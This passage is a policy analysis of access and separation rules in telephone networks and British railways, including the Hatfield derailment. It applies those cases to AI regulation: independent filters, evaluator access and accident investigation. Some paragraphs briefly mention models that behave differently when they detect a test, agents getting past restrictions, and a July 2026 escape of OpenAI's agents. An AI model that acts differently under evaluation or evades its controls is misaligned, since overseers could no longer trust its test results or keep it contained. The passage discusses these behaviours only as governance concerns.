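Before Part 68 took effect, state regulators and their national association studied 1,523 cases of trouble to measure the harm from outside equipment. They concluded in 1973 that customers' equipment had made telephone service worse. Five weeks later, the FCC reported that the same data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own, according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*.

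A list of faults in outside equipment proves little without the failure rate of AT&T's own equipment, so the FCC's comparison was more informative than the state regulators' count. But the comparison can't show that direct connection was safe, because in 1973 AT&T's terms still required outside equipment to have a protective device, which may have prevented some harm.

One case shows that the danger to the network was real. Phonemate wanted to connect an answering machine powered by four batteries, and the FCC assumed that four batteries could not hurt the network. But the design was faulty and could have caused harm under some conditions. AT&T agreed to supply protective circuitry for Phonemate to build into each machine. The case supports testing products before connecting them, but it also shows that a manufacturer could build in the protection so that customers didn't have to rent a separate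 box.

No known published study has compared damage to the network before and after direct connection. The best evidence comes from two decades later, when the FCC suggested at public meetings in 1999 that it might abolish the limits. Telephone companies and equipment makers both wanted to keep them, and telephone companies also wanted legal backing for disconnecting harmful equipment. This suggests that badly designed equipment was still a risk but that the limits were controlling it. A count of faults would be stronger evidence, since established manufacturers may also have liked rules that kept out careless newcomers.

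The effect on the equipment market is clearer. The FCC credited Part 68 with lower prices and a wide range of new products, including computer modems. In July 1978, shortly after direct connection began, telephone companies still had about 1.16 million protective devices in use, so demand for outside equipment had been substantial even when customers had to connect it through one of these devices.

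The main weakness of Part 68 was that its rules went out of date. They began as 112 pages of procedures and specifications, which the FCC could change only through a formal rulemaking. New technologies such as DSL, which carries broadband over telephone wires, had to start under temporary waivers. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Adopting Technical Criteria and Approving Terminal Equipment* (2001) handed most of the work of setting limits and checking products to private bodies. The FCC kept the power to settle disputes, and the rules in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, still define harm to the network.

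Judge Widener also objected that the rules could raise household telephone bills, because telephone companies charged businesses more than cost for equipment and used the surplus to keep those bills down. The state regulators' association estimated that looser connection rules would cost consumers $360 million to $740 million a year by 1980. The majority of the court replied that customers had been free to buy outside equipment since 1969, and that states could subsidise households in other ways. Widener answered that few people would buy a telephone if they also had to rent a protective device to use it. If so, the device requirement had been suppressing competition, and removing it could raise household bills as he feared.

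### Breaking up AT&T

Part 68 did not help MCI and other companies that wanted to sell long-distance calls. Nearly all their customers used local lines owned by AT&T, which also sold long-distance calls. The US government sued AT&T in 1974. According to the *Supplemented Statement of Mark Rosenblum*, the government accused AT&T of denying competitors local connections or overcharging for them, negotiating in bad faith, and delaying technical information that competitors needed to develop new services.

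The government described AT&T as able to switch methods whenever a regulator stopped one. After hearing the government's evidence, the trial judge refused AT&T's request to dismiss the case (*United States v. American Tel. & Tel. Co.*, Greene, 1981). AT&T settled in January 1982, and the court approved the settlement, with changes, that August.

On 1 January 1984, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional groups. It kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories. The local companies had to offer every long-distance company connections as good as AT&T's. Before then, MCI customers often had to dial more than 20 digits to make a call.

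Separation changed the local companies' incentives. A supplier that also runs its own application can gain by giving rivals poor access, as the earlier price ceiling example showed. A supplier with no application of its own earns the same whichever company serves the user, and loses money if poor access makes the user give up.

AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to a little over half by 1995. Prices fell too, but that is weaker evidence because regulators were also cutting the fees that long-distance companies paid to use local lines. The equal-connection rule took effect alongside the break-up, so the change in market share can't show how much of the improvement depended on separate ownership.

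*The Breakup of the Bell System and Its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compared telecommunications patents with patents in other fields and found that the break-up increased telecommunications patenting by American inventors by 19%. Companies outside the Bell System accounted for the increase, while AT&T's successors patented less. Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, and cheap computing was changing the industry at the same time. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with AT&T's claim that outsiders would hold back the telephone system.

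The break-up left the local monopolies in place. To stop them from doing what AT&T had done, the settlement barred them from long-distance calls, manufacturing and information services. They spent years asking the court for exemptions, and Judge Greene supervised the industry until Congress replaced the settlement in 1996.

The break-up also threatened emergency communications, which the Defense Department had relied on AT&T alone to plan and restore. The settlement therefore required the local companies to maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. They could do this by agreement, but only because someone had identified the function before the break-up and written it into the terms.

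### Openreach

Britain tried a less drastic form of separation. BT, the former state monopoly, owned most of the lines to homes and businesses and also sold telephone and broadband services. In 2005 it promised the regulator, Ofcom, that it would put the lines under a separate division called Openreach, and in return avoided an investigation that could have led to a break-up. Openreach opened in January 2006 with its own managers, whose bonuses did not depend on the results of BT's other businesses.

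BT also had to give competitors many of the same products as its own retail business, at the same price and through the same ordering systems. Regulators call this equivalence of inputs. It is stricter than a duty to provide reasonable access because the owner's staff have to use the same ordering system as competitors, which gives the owner a reason to fix it if it is bad. Competitors can also compare their waiting times with those of the owner's retail business.

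Competitors had leased roughly 200,000 lines at the end of 2005 and more than 5 million three years later. The separation probably helped, but BT had also cut its charges sharply in 2004, and demand for broadband was growing quickly. The increase alone does not show how much each contributed.

BT had to treat competitors equally on existing products, but it still decided what to build next. Ofcom concluded in 2016 that BT could still favour its retail business when it set Openreach's budget and chose where to invest. Monitoring daily orders could not reveal such favouritism, because there was no service to compare on a network BT had decided not to build.

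In March 2017, Ofcom fined BT £42 million because Openreach had misused its contract terms to extend the deadlines for installing high-speed business lines, which reduced the compensation it owed other companies for delays. The same month, BT agreed to make Openreach a legally separate company with its own staff and a mostly independent board, though BT still owned it.

Openreach's full-fibre network grew from fewer than a million homes and businesses at the start of 2018 to about 18 million by spring 2025. Legal separation may have made Openreach more willing to invest. But Ofcom also gave Openreach more freedom over fibre prices and increased the threat from competing networks by making it easier for other companies to lay fibre in BT's underground ducts.

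### Leasing parts of the network

The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 tried to create competition in local telephone service by requiring the monopolies left after AT&T's break-up to lease parts of their networks to competitors. These parts included the wire to a customer's home and the switches that direct calls. A new company could rent only the wire and install its own switch, or rent everything it needed and sell the service under its own name.

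The FCC told state regulators to base the price on what the part would cost in an efficient network built with current technology, a method called total element long-run incremental cost (TELRIC). For example, if an efficient company would now spend $800 to build a line that lasts 20 years, and investors require a 10% return, the company must recover about $94 a year. Another $40 for upkeep brings the price to about $134 a year, or $11.16 a month.

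The actual owner may have paid $1,200 for the same line and would need $15.08 a month to earn the same return over the line's full life. Local companies complained that the lease rates were based on the cost of a hypothetical network instead of the ones they had built. Supporters replied that in a competitive market, a company can't charge more because it built when costs were higher. The Supreme Court upheld the FCC's method in 2002.

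The rule had a more serious effect on risky investments. Suppose a company can spend 100 on a new network that is equally likely to be worth 150 or 60, depending on whether customers like it. On average it is worth 105, so the company builds it. But if the company expects regulators to make it share a successful network at a price that reduces the network's value to 110, the average falls to 85 and the company does not build. That price still gives a 10% return on a successful network, but it does not compensate the company for the chance of failure. Regulators can avoid this by allowing a higher return on risky investments, but they have to estimate the risk before anyone knows the result.

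Competitors also depended on the local company's ordering systems. When a competitor won a customer, it sent the local company an electronic order, and often a technician then had to move the customer's wire to different equipment. If the local company lost the order, the customer could lose service and would probably blame the competitor. In late 1999, Bell Atlantic's systems in New York lost or delayed large numbers of competitors' orders. Bell Atlantic agreed to pay $3 million to the US Treasury and $10 million to the competitors. The dispute later led to the Supreme Court's *Trinko* judgment.

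The 1996 Act gave the regional companies a reason to cooperate. They could sell long-distance service to their local customers only after showing the FCC that they had opened their local networks. Bell Atlantic had just received this permission in New York when the trouble with orders emerged. This kind of incentive weakens once the regulator grants the reward, so regulators also need to measure performance and impose penalties afterwards.

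Courts repeatedly ruled that the FCC had made companies share too much. In 2003 the FCC exempted most new fibre lines to homes from sharing and began to end competitors' right to lease only the part of a copper line that carries broadband. After another defeat in court, it ended the duty to lease switches at regulated prices, with a transition until March 2006. Competitors' use of fully leased lines had peaked in 2004 at about 17 million. Many of these competitors had built little of their own network and could not continue on the new terms. AT&T, a new entrant in local service, stopped seeking new residential customers in 2004. SBC, one of its former local companies, bought AT&T the next year and took its name.

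### Investment and quality

Whether compulsory leasing helped depends partly on whether one measures what companies build or what customers receive. Grajek and Röller (2012), in *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, followed more than 70 fixed-line operators in 20 European countries over ten years and compared the value of the operators' infrastructure with an index of how strongly each country regulated access. Stronger regulation reduced investment by the former monopolies, by individual entrants and by the industry as a whole.

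Investment could also affect regulation, because regulators may open a network once its owner has invested in it. Grajek and Röller modelled this and found that regulators later required more access where former monopolies had invested more. This creates a commitment problem, because a regulator can promise before construction to leave a new network alone but has a reason to break that promise once the network exists.

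The result for former monopolies is less certain than the one for entrants. In an earlier paper (2008), Friederiszick, Grajek and Röller used a related dataset of 180 fixed-line and mobile operators in 25 countries. They also found that strict access rules discouraged entrants from building fixed-line infrastructure, but found no effect on the former monopolies. An index of legal rules is also a rough measure, because countries with the same rule can enforce it very differently. Lower investment isn't always a loss. If an entrant leases a line instead of laying a second one beside it, the industry invests less, but customers may be no worse off.

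In *Unbundling the Incumbent*, Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven (2015) studied how open access affected customers, using data from 2005 to 2009 on more than 5,500 British telephone exchanges, the local buildings where customers' lines meet. Competitors began leasing lines at different exchanges at different times, so the researchers could compare places under the same national rules. Early in the period, the arrival of competitors increased the share of households with broadband. By the end it no longer did, but it was still associated with faster connections, because competitors installed better equipment at their end of the leased lines.

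Competitors chose which exchanges to enter, and they probably preferred places where demand was growing or people wanted faster connections. The researchers tried to correct for this, but they could not assign competitors to exchanges at random. Their data also end before Britain had much fibre, so they can't show whether leasing copper lines delayed the next network.

Competition from cable networks, which did not have to share their lines, increased the number of broadband customers and the quality of service. A competitor that owned its whole network could improve parts that a company leasing lines could not change.

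American evidence suggests that sharing rules held back DSL growth. In *Natural Experiments in U.S. Broadband Regulation* (2008), Hazlett and Caliskan found that after the FCC relaxed its sharing rules in 2003 and 2005, DSL had about 65% more subscribers by the end of 2006 than its earlier trend predicted. They used cable broadband, which had never faced the same rules, as a comparison. But the estimate depends on the assumption that DSL would otherwise have kept growing along a straight line, and new technologies often grow slowly at first and then speed up.

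The studies can all be right, because leasing can improve service on an existing network while making companies less willing to build a new one. The net effect then depends on how long the old network will remain useful and whether anyone else can build its replacement.

### What carries over to AI

AT&T was partly right that outside equipment could be dangerous, and the FCC made progress by asking what the danger was, who faced it, and how to test for it. A regulator could ask the same questions of an AI developer that refuses an independent filter. A filter might slow the service, leak customers' conversations, or record a model's reasoning so that a competitor could copy it. The regulator could set limits on delay, storage and copying, and apply them to the developer's own filter as well. Makers of safety tools are in much the same position as Thomas Carter was, and Part 68 is a good model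 for rules covering their products.

Part 68 is a worse precedent for access to a capable AI model. A telephone's signal strength does not depend on the caller's intentions, but the danger of a model's answer can depend on who is asking and what else they know. Suppose a model refuses all of 10,000 dangerous test requests. If future requests resemble the test, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. That would still allow up to about 3,000 failures in 10 million such requests, and the test would not cover jailbreaks invented later. A regulator could still publish a threshold, but passing it would not show that a model was safe in the way that passing Part 68 showed a modem was safe for the network.

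Evaluators fall between these cases because regulators could specify in advance how evaluators must log in, store data and protect a model's weights, but would find it harder to specify which findings are too dangerous to publish. Part 68's disconnection procedure may be more useful here than its electrical limits. Under a similar procedure, a developer could suspend an evaluator immediately, but would have to give a reason, allow the evaluator to correct the problem, and accept an outside decision if the two still disagreed.

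The telephone remedies also took years. Nearly eight years passed between Hush-A-Phone's complaint and its victory in court, and about nine between the Carterfone decision and direct connection. By contrast, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 and put a model of the same class on general sale two months later. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) argues that AI products change quickly but the industry's structure is fairly stable, so regulators need not wait. This argument is more convincing for rules about how cloud companies treat their customers than for lists of capabilities that models must not have.

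Separation could remove a developer's motive to favour its own applications over its customers', but it would not give the developer a reason to admit evaluators, since a company that sells only a model can still be harmed by a bad report. Narechania and Sitaraman support separation as a tool for AI but would not separate chips from cloud computing for now, because integrating them may have benefits. They suggest rules on equal treatment and compatibility at those layers instead. The Openreach cases suggest that such rules work best for existing products with features that competitors can compare, such as API speed, and give little protection against decisions about what to build or for whom.

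A cost-based price would be hard to set for models. Engineers could estimate the cost of an efficient telephone line because lines were much alike and lasted for decades. A developer may spend heavily on several training runs before one produces a model worth selling, and that model may be out of date within a year. Regulators who counted only the cost of the successful run would repeat the mistake in the network example. This objection applies mainly to deployers, who would use the model to compete with its owner. An evaluator needs a small amount of access for a limited time, so even free access would reduce the return on a successful model only slightly.

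## What rail access and separation rules did to cost and safety

The evidence on telephone access rules is mostly about prices and investment, but railways allow a better test of how such rules affect safety. Governments have made railway owners share their lines or give up businesses that competed with their customers, and have recorded railway accidents for decades. The American rules came first and dealt mainly with competition. Britain later divided a working railway among about a hundred organisations, and researchers have compared its accident record before and after the division.

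### The coal railways

In the early 1900s, a handful of railways owned most of the anthracite mines in eastern Pennsylvania as well as the lines that took the coal to market. Independent mines had to pay a competitor to carry their coal, and a rule that everyone pay the same rate would not have protected them. Suppose coal sold for $5 a ton in New York and cost $2 to mine and $1 to carry. If the railway charged every mine $3.50 a ton to carry coal, an independent mine would lose 50 cents a ton. The railway's own mine would show the same loss, but the railway would earn $2.50 a ton on carriage, for an overall profit of $2.

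Congress therefore went beyond requiring equal rates. In the Hepburn Act of 1906, it banned railways from carrying across state lines any goods they had mined, made or held an interest in. This commodities clause exempted timber and anything the railway needed for its own use, such as coal for its locomotives. It was an early example of structural separation, a rule that the owner of one layer of a supply chain may not also run a business at another.

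The Supreme Court upheld the clause in 1909 but decided that a railway that owned shares in a coal company had no "interest" in that company's coal. Railways could therefore comply by moving their mines into subsidiaries. The Court closed part of this gap in 1911, when it ruled that a railway could not run a coal company as one of its own departments, and in 1920, when it ordered the Reading group to separate its railways from its coal business. Congress repealed the clause in 1995.

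A ban on cloud companies hosting their own models would raise the same problem of definition. If it covered only models that a cloud company had built or owned outright, it would apply to Gemini on Google's cloud but not to Claude, even though Google owns shares in Anthropic.

### The crossings at St. Louis

About two dozen railways met at St. Louis in the early 1900s, and their freight could cross the Mississippi there only by two railway bridges or a ferry. The Terminal Railroad Association, which fourteen of the railways owned, had gained control of all three. Steep ground near the river made it impractical to build another route into the city, and a railway could join the Association only if every member agreed.

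In 1912 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* that this arrangement violated antitrust law. But it also saw benefits in running the terminals as one system, so it did not break up the Association immediately. It ordered the members to admit any other railway as a co-owner on fair terms, and to serve railways that did not join on terms as nearly equal as possible. If the members failed to reorganise, the lower court was to separate the crossings again. The case later became a starting point for the law on essential facilities, which are inputs that rivals need and cannot reasonably duplicate.

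The order was workable partly because the Association's crossings already handled freight from both its owners and other railways, so the court could require similar terms for both. A deployer that wants ordinary API access to a model is in much the same position as a railway outside the Association. But developers do not sell the public access to a model's activations, so a court ordering that access for an evaluator would itself have to set the price, the security rules and the limits on publication.

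### Forty years without a switching order

Most American freight railways own their tracks and can generally keep other railways off them, so a factory on a single railway's line has only one possible carrier. Reciprocal switching gives the factory a choice. That railway moves the wagons a short distance to a junction with a competitor, which carries them the rest of the way. The competitor pays a fee for the short trip and keeps most of the revenue, according to Scudder (2025) in *Grand Trunk Corporation v. Surface Transportation Board*.

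Before 1980, American rail regulators required too much access. The Surface Transportation Board's *Eliminating Regulatory Barriers to Competition* (2026) says that regulators kept routes open over practically every combination of tracks between two places, at the same price regardless of what each route cost to run. By the 1970s the industry was in financial crisis, and Congress considered the large number of uneconomic routes one of the causes.

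The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 let railways close such routes more easily. It also allowed the federal regulator to order reciprocal switching to protect customers with only one railway. In 1985 the regulator adopted rules negotiated by the railways' association and the main association of freight customers. To get a switching order, a customer had to show that the railway had abused its market power.

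The regulator has never issued an order under those rules. Customers petitioned for switching four times and lost each time, and by 2025 none had petitioned for thirty years. When the rules were written, none of the largest railways earned what the regulator considered adequate revenue, but five of today's six largest have done so in at least two of the past four years. The Surface Transportation Board, which replaced the earlier regulator in 1996, now thinks the rules kept customers from getting switching orders.

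The Surface Transportation Board tried a different trigger for switching orders after a service crisis in 2022, which *Federal court vacates STB's reciprocal switching rule* (Stephens, 2025) connects to crew shortages at the four biggest US railways. According to *STB Adopts Final Rule For Reciprocal Switching* (Surface Transportation Board, 2024), a customer with access to only one large railway could ask for an order if service fell below specified levels. The Board would look at whether trains arrived on time, journey times were consistent, and the railway collected and delivered wagons on schedule. Railways had to report these figures every week, so customers no longer needed evidence of a railway's motives.

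A federal appeals court struck down this rule in July 2025, before the Board was known to have used it. Judge Scudder explained that the 1980 law allows a switching order only if the Board finds the existing service inadequate. The Board had set measurable standards but had expressly said that failing them was not a finding of inadequate service. Under the rule, it could have ordered switching even after a railway had fixed the problem.

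In January 2026 the Surface Transportation Board proposed repealing the 1985 rules and deciding each request on its facts. The coal, chemical, cement and petroleum industries supported the repeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Oil and Chemical Sectors Back Repeal of Railroad Access Limits* (2026). The proposal was still under review on 6 November, when the Board's *Case Status* page listed the next action as due that month. The Board expected to return to the 2024 rule in March 2027.

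An AI access duty would probably fail as the 1985 rules did if it required evaluators to prove a developer's bad motive, since the developer would hold most of the evidence. A measurable trigger, such as a deadline for answering requests, would be easier to enforce. But the 2024 rule had measurable triggers and still failed in court, because the Board had not connected them to the finding that Congress required.

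### Separating track from trains

European governments used separation mainly to let new companies run trains on existing lines. Directive 91/440, which the European Community adopted in 1991, required separate accounts for track and train services and gave some international operators rights to use other countries' tracks. Separate accounts make it easier to see whether a railway is charging its own trains less than it charges competitors. The directive allowed separate ownership of track and trains but did not require it. Sweden had set up a separate track authority in 1988, while Germany kept track and trains in separate subsidiaries of one group.

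Britain went much further. Under the Railways Act 1993, the government divided British Rail into about 100 organisations and privatised them from April 1994 (Evans 2007, *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*). Railtrack took over the tracks and signals, and its shares began trading in 1996. Other companies ran the trains, leased them out, maintained the track or replaced it. The table shows who did each job at Hatfield, north of London, in 2000. British Rail had been responsible for all of these jobs before privatisation.

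| Task | Company |
|---|---|
| Owning the track and setting standards for it | Railtrack |
| Inspecting and maintaining the track | Balfour Beatty, under contract to Railtrack |
| Replacing worn rail | Jarvis, under a separate contract with Railtrack |
| Running the train | Great North Eastern Railway (GNER) |
| Owning the train | A leasing company |

### How the rail at Hatfield broke

The rail had gauge corner cracking. Wheels repeatedly pressing on the inner edge of a rail's head cause small cracks at or near the surface, which can grow downwards until the rail breaks. According to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Hatfield report*, the rail industry's own inquiry found evidence that Railtrack had known about cracks two years before the accident.

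Balfour Beatty was responsible for inspecting the track, and someone had looked at this stretch in the week before the accident. Railtrack also used ultrasound to find defects inside rails, but the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), then the safety regulator, said the ultrasound methods did not appear to have been developed specifically for this type of crack, BreakingNews.ie reported.

The plan to replace the rail required several companies to coordinate, because Balfour Beatty maintained the old rail, Jarvis was to install the new one, and Railtrack had to pay for the work and close the line. Slowing the trains in the meantime would have reduced the risk. But Railtrack's contracts generally required it to compensate train operators for delays it caused, so it had a financial reason to avoid speed limits. By October 2000 nobody had replaced the rail, and trains were still passing at full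 speed.

On 17 October, a GNER train from London to Leeds reached the curve at 115 miles an hour. The outer rail shattered under it into more than 300 pieces. The derailment killed four people and injured 70, according to the North Mymms History Project (2023).

Days later the HSE said this form of metal fatigue was "yet to be fully understood" (The Independent, *Experts say they don't understand cause of accident*). Railtrack did not know how many other rails were close to breaking, so it imposed more than 1,000 emergency speed limits and disrupted the network for months. Railtrack went into administration, a form of insolvency, a year later. Network Rail, a company without shareholders, took over the track in 2002.

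The final official report, in 2006, blamed Balfour Beatty for failing to manage track inspection and maintenance, and Railtrack for failing to manage Balfour Beatty. According to the trade magazine Building, a court had cleared Balfour Beatty of corporate manslaughter and fined it £10 million, which judges later reduced to £7.5 million.

The accident was therefore a failure of coordination, most importantly between the track's owner and its maintenance contractors rather than between the owner and the train operators. A company that owns the track but runs no trains can still employ its own maintenance staff, as Network Rail began to do within a few years of taking over.

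A single organisation can also miss a known danger. In 1988, while British Rail still ran the whole network, a wiring mistake by its staff caused a collision at Clapham Junction in London that killed 35 people. In 2007, after Network Rail had taken maintenance back from contractors, a train derailed at Grayrigg in north-west England on faulty points, the moving rails that guide trains from one track to another. Investigators found that Network Rail had missed an inspection and did not fully understand how to maintain the points, according to SHP Online's *Design flaw and inspection failure caused Grayrigg derailment*.

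### Comparing accidents before and after privatisation

Evans tested whether accidents like Hatfield were part of a wider decline in safety. His study covered almost all fatal railway accidents in Britain from 1967 to 2003, along with the most important non-fatal train accidents. He measured British Rail's safety trend over the 27 years to 1993, extended it to later years, and compared it with the actual record. He used the trend because safety had been improving for decades before privatisation, so a simple comparison of averages would have made the private railway look good even if privatisation had slowed the improvement.

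Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, gives the formula for trends of this kind:

Expected accidents in year t = a × (train-kilometres in year t) × e^(βt)

Here *a* sets the overall level and β is the yearly rate of change. The formula adjusts for traffic because more trains would produce more accidents even if each journey were equally safe. Accidents are assumed to follow a Poisson process, meaning they happen independently and their number varies randomly around the expected number.

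Fatal collisions and derailments per train-kilometre in Britain fell by an estimated 5.5% a year from 1967 to 2003, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. That rate amounts to a fall of about 42% over ten years, or between about 28% and 54% allowing for the standard error. Accidents to individuals, such as passengers or track workers struck by trains, fell by an estimated 4.5% a year. The standard error for these was smaller, at 0.2 points, because they are much more common.

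The private railway had fewer accidents of every type than British Rail's trend predicted. Evans estimated that about 150 people were alive who would otherwise probably have died, according to BBC News' *Rail 'safer' after privatisation* (2007). Only deaths in collisions and derailments were higher than expected, because of the October 1999 collision at Ladbroke Grove in London, which killed 31 people after a driver passed a red signal. Evans found no evidence that privatisation had made the railway less safe.

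Deaths rose above the forecast while accidents fell below it because the number of people killed varies widely from one accident to another. *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) estimates 0.20 fatal accidents and 0.81 deaths a year for 2017, or about four deaths per accident. Ladbroke Grove killed as many people as nearly eight average accidents, so a railway could prevent several ordinary accidents and still have more deaths over a decade.

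The rail analyst Christian Wolmar disagreed with Evans and argued that privatisation had contributed to crashes, including Hatfield. Both could be right, because dividing up the work may have caused one accident while better signalling, stronger carriages or more careful management prevented others. Evans's comparison measures the combined effect of everything that changed, so it cannot isolate the effect of dividing up the railway.

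It could also miss moderate harm, because fatal collisions are rare. Suppose the old trend predicted ten such accidents in a decade, but privatisation raised the true average to 13. Under a standard statistical test, researchers would need at least 16 accidents to conclude that safety had worsened, and the chance of seeing that many would be only 24%. The results for the more common accidents to individuals are stronger evidence, but those accidents depend less on coordination between the track owner and its contractors.

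Other countries' trends suggest that much of the improvement was unrelated to privatisation or separation. Fatal collisions and derailments per train-kilometre fell by 6.3% a year across the European Union from 1990 to 2009. In Japan, train accidents fell by 6.5% a year from 1971 to 2006, though this figure also includes non-fatal accidents. Evans found no evidence of harm from railway reform in Japan or the United States either, but these countries mostly kept track and trains together, so their records provide little evidence about the effects of separation.

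Britain's train crashes became even rarer after the period that Evans first studied. By the end of 2019, the main lines had gone twelve calendar years without a fatal collision, derailment or overrun. In August 2020, a train hit debris that had washed onto the track near Carmont in Scotland, and three people died. Investigators found that a contractor had not built a drain beside the line as designed, and that Network Rail had not noticed, even though it owned the track and maintained it with its own staff.

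### Separation costs more on busy lines

Mizutani and Uranishi (2013), in *Does Vertical Separation Reduce Cost?*, studied 30 railway organisations in 23 European and East Asian countries from 1994 to 2007. They estimated how a railway's total cost depended on its output, the prices it paid and its structure. They found that separating track from trains reduced costs on lightly used networks but increased them on busy ones. Separating freight from passenger services also reduced costs.

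One likely reason is that companies have more to coordinate on a busy line. If a track owner closes a line for four hours of repairs and one train an hour normally uses it, four trains need another route or a later departure. If ten trains an hour use it, forty do, perhaps run by several companies that each want compensation. An integrated railway can weigh the cost of the delays against the cost of postponing the repairs, with no contract to negotiate.

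Separating track from trains is therefore expensive in Britain. According to Evans, an average kilometre of its network carried about 89 trains a day in the 2000s, compared with 54 in the European Union and 17 in the United States. But countries chose whether to separate their railways and often made other reforms at the same time. With only 30 organisations in the study, it is hard to rule out that some of those reforms caused the difference in cost.

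In Britain, costs rose sharply after the Hatfield rail accident. Smith (2004), in *Are Britain's railways costing too much?*, found that the railway's productivity after the accident was at its lowest in the four decades since 1963. The need to catch up on investment did not fully explain this. Smith suggested that an excessive focus on safety might be part of the reason, and that it had also drawn attention away from punctuality.

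Heavy spending on safety after a disaster may save few lives. Evans notes that political and legal pressure often leads railways to adopt safety measures that cost far more than their benefits are worth. The best-documented examples are systems that automatically stop a train when its driver misses a signal. So part of the cost after Hatfield may have come from the reaction to the accident rather than from having separate companies. But an integrated railway that knew the condition of its rails might have needed fewer emergency speed limits.

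### Putting the railway back together

Britain is now reversing much of the separation. A 2024 law returns passenger train companies to public ownership as their contracts end, and in May 2025 South Western Railway became the first to transfer under it. In November 2025 the government introduced a Railways Bill to create Great British Railways, a public body that would manage the track and run most passenger trains. The government argued mainly that divided responsibility had made the railway expensive, unreliable and confusing to use, not that it had made trains more dangerous.

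Freight companies and some independent passenger operators would still need the same tracks. Under the bill as introduced, Great British Railways would decide who could use them and how much to charge, and operators could appeal to the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), the railway's economic and safety regulator. This would bring back the conflict of interest that separation was meant to remove, because Great British Railways would divide space on busy lines between its own trains and those of its competitors.

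### A regulator and an investigator

In the first years after privatisation, each train operator had to write a safety case, a document explaining how it would control its risks, and Railtrack decided whether to accept it. The HSE reviewed Railtrack's own safety case. Railtrack earned money from the operators it was judging, so it had a reason to be lenient. It could also have used safety as an excuse to obstruct an operator it disliked.

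After Ladbroke Grove, the HSE took over decisions on all safety cases. Since 2006, train operators have needed a safety certificate and track owners a safety authorisation, both from the ORR (then called the Office of Rail Regulation). A new train company therefore has to satisfy a public authority that it can operate safely, and the track owner cannot set its own standard.

AI developers are in a similar position to Railtrack when they decide whether an outside evaluator can protect a model's weights or whether another company's filter is secure. A public authority could certify the evaluator once, with the certification applying to all developers. Developers could still limit what a certified evaluator did with a particular model, just as a certified train company still has to obey signals and speed limits.

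Britain also separated accident investigation from the rail companies and the safety regulator. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), which began work in 2005, operates under a 2003 law and European rules that require independent investigations. According to its *Annual Report 2006* (2007), RAIB aims to improve safety without apportioning blame or liability. Its inspectors can enter railway property, take evidence and require witnesses to answer questions.

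A separate investigator can examine the regulator's mistakes as well as the companies', and can publish without waiting for a prosecution to end. The Health and Safety Executive's *Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board* said that the board could not produce a final report until the position on possible legal proceedings was clear, though the board had already shared technical findings with the industry. The final report came out almost six years after the accident. By contrast, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Derailment of a freight train at Cricklewood Curve* (2007) appeared within a year of the derailment. That accident was much less serious, but the branch's report on Grayrigg, where a passenger died, took less than two years.

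The RAIB can recommend changes but cannot order companies to make them. It sends most of its recommendations to the safety regulator, which must make sure that companies consider them and, where appropriate, act on them. The regulator must then tell the RAIB what the companies did. The reports the RAIB published in 2006 contained 133 recommendations, and its annual report lists the status of each one, so readers can see whether a company or the regulator has left a problem unresolved.

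METR and Redwood Research examined the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents at OpenAI's invitation and on terms OpenAI had agreed to. No body comparable to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) investigated it. An investigator with the RAIB's powers could have set its own questions and demanded the evidence. It would also have needed technical staff and secure computers to run the model, because a legal right to the weights would be of little use without them.

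### How far the comparison with AI goes

Hatfield is a reason for a regulator to find out, before separating the companies involved, who has the information and authority to stop a dangerous system. If DoorDash's voice assistant began giving harmful advice, DoorDash might see the complaints, Amazon would run the servers, and Anthropic would understand the model best. Each could wait for another to act. A contract or a law could name the company that has to suspend the service. It could also protect that company from claims for lost business if it acts in good faith, a protection Railtrack did not have when it had to pay for delays.

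The railway cost studies suggest that separation costs more where companies have to coordinate often. Anthropic helps Amazon develop its Trainium chips, and engineers who improve a chip and a model together may need to exchange information every day. A deployer that sends text through a stable API needs much less coordination. If this also holds for AI, separating a model developer from the applications built on its API would cost less than separating it from its chip designers. No known study has tested this on AI firms.

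Evans's method would be hard to apply to AI. A derailment leaves a damaged train in a known place, and governments have counted fatal accidents in much the same way for decades. If a model gives someone bad medical advice or helps a criminal write a program, the developer may never find out, and evaluators may disagree about whether the model caused the harm. AI models also change so quickly that regulators have no equivalent of British Rail's 27-year trend for comparison.

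Failures also spread differently in AI than on a railway. The cracked rail at Hatfield could derail only the trains that passed over it, although other rails had similar cracks. A flaw in a popular model is present in every copy, and an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly and share it. Unlike cracks in a rail, people who attack AI systems adapt to avoid inspection, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. A long period without accidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety for AI than for a railway.

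Railways measure risk by counting deaths and also the times a train passes a red signal. Few of these mistakes end in a crash, but railways record them because they were the most common known cause of fatal collisions and derailments in Europe from 1990 to 2010. AI developers and deployers could similarly record each time a monitor stopped a dangerous action or an agent got past a restriction. If they used the same definitions and also reported how many actions their systems took, a regulator could compare integrated and separate firms long before there were enough serious accidents to compare.

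## Access duties in competition law and AI law

As of December 2026, neither US federal law nor EU law lets an independent evaluator demand, in its own name, to test a closed model. Deployers and makers of safety tools are in a somewhat better position because they often compete with the firms they depend on, and competition law sometimes protects competitors. Newer AI laws aim at safety, but they give most powers to public authorities. How much any of these rules helps an outsider depends on who may demand access, what they may access, on what terms, when the owner may refuse, and who enforces the duty.

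### An essential facility in American law

In 1983 a federal appeals court decided MCI's own lawsuit against AT&T, which concerned the local connections that MCI needed to sell long-distance calls. The judgment, *MCI v. AT&T*, sets out four things that a plaintiff must prove:

1. A monopolist controls an essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has denied the competitor the use of it.
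4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

MCI could prove all four, because it could not build a second set of local lines and AT&T had no good technical reason to refuse connections.

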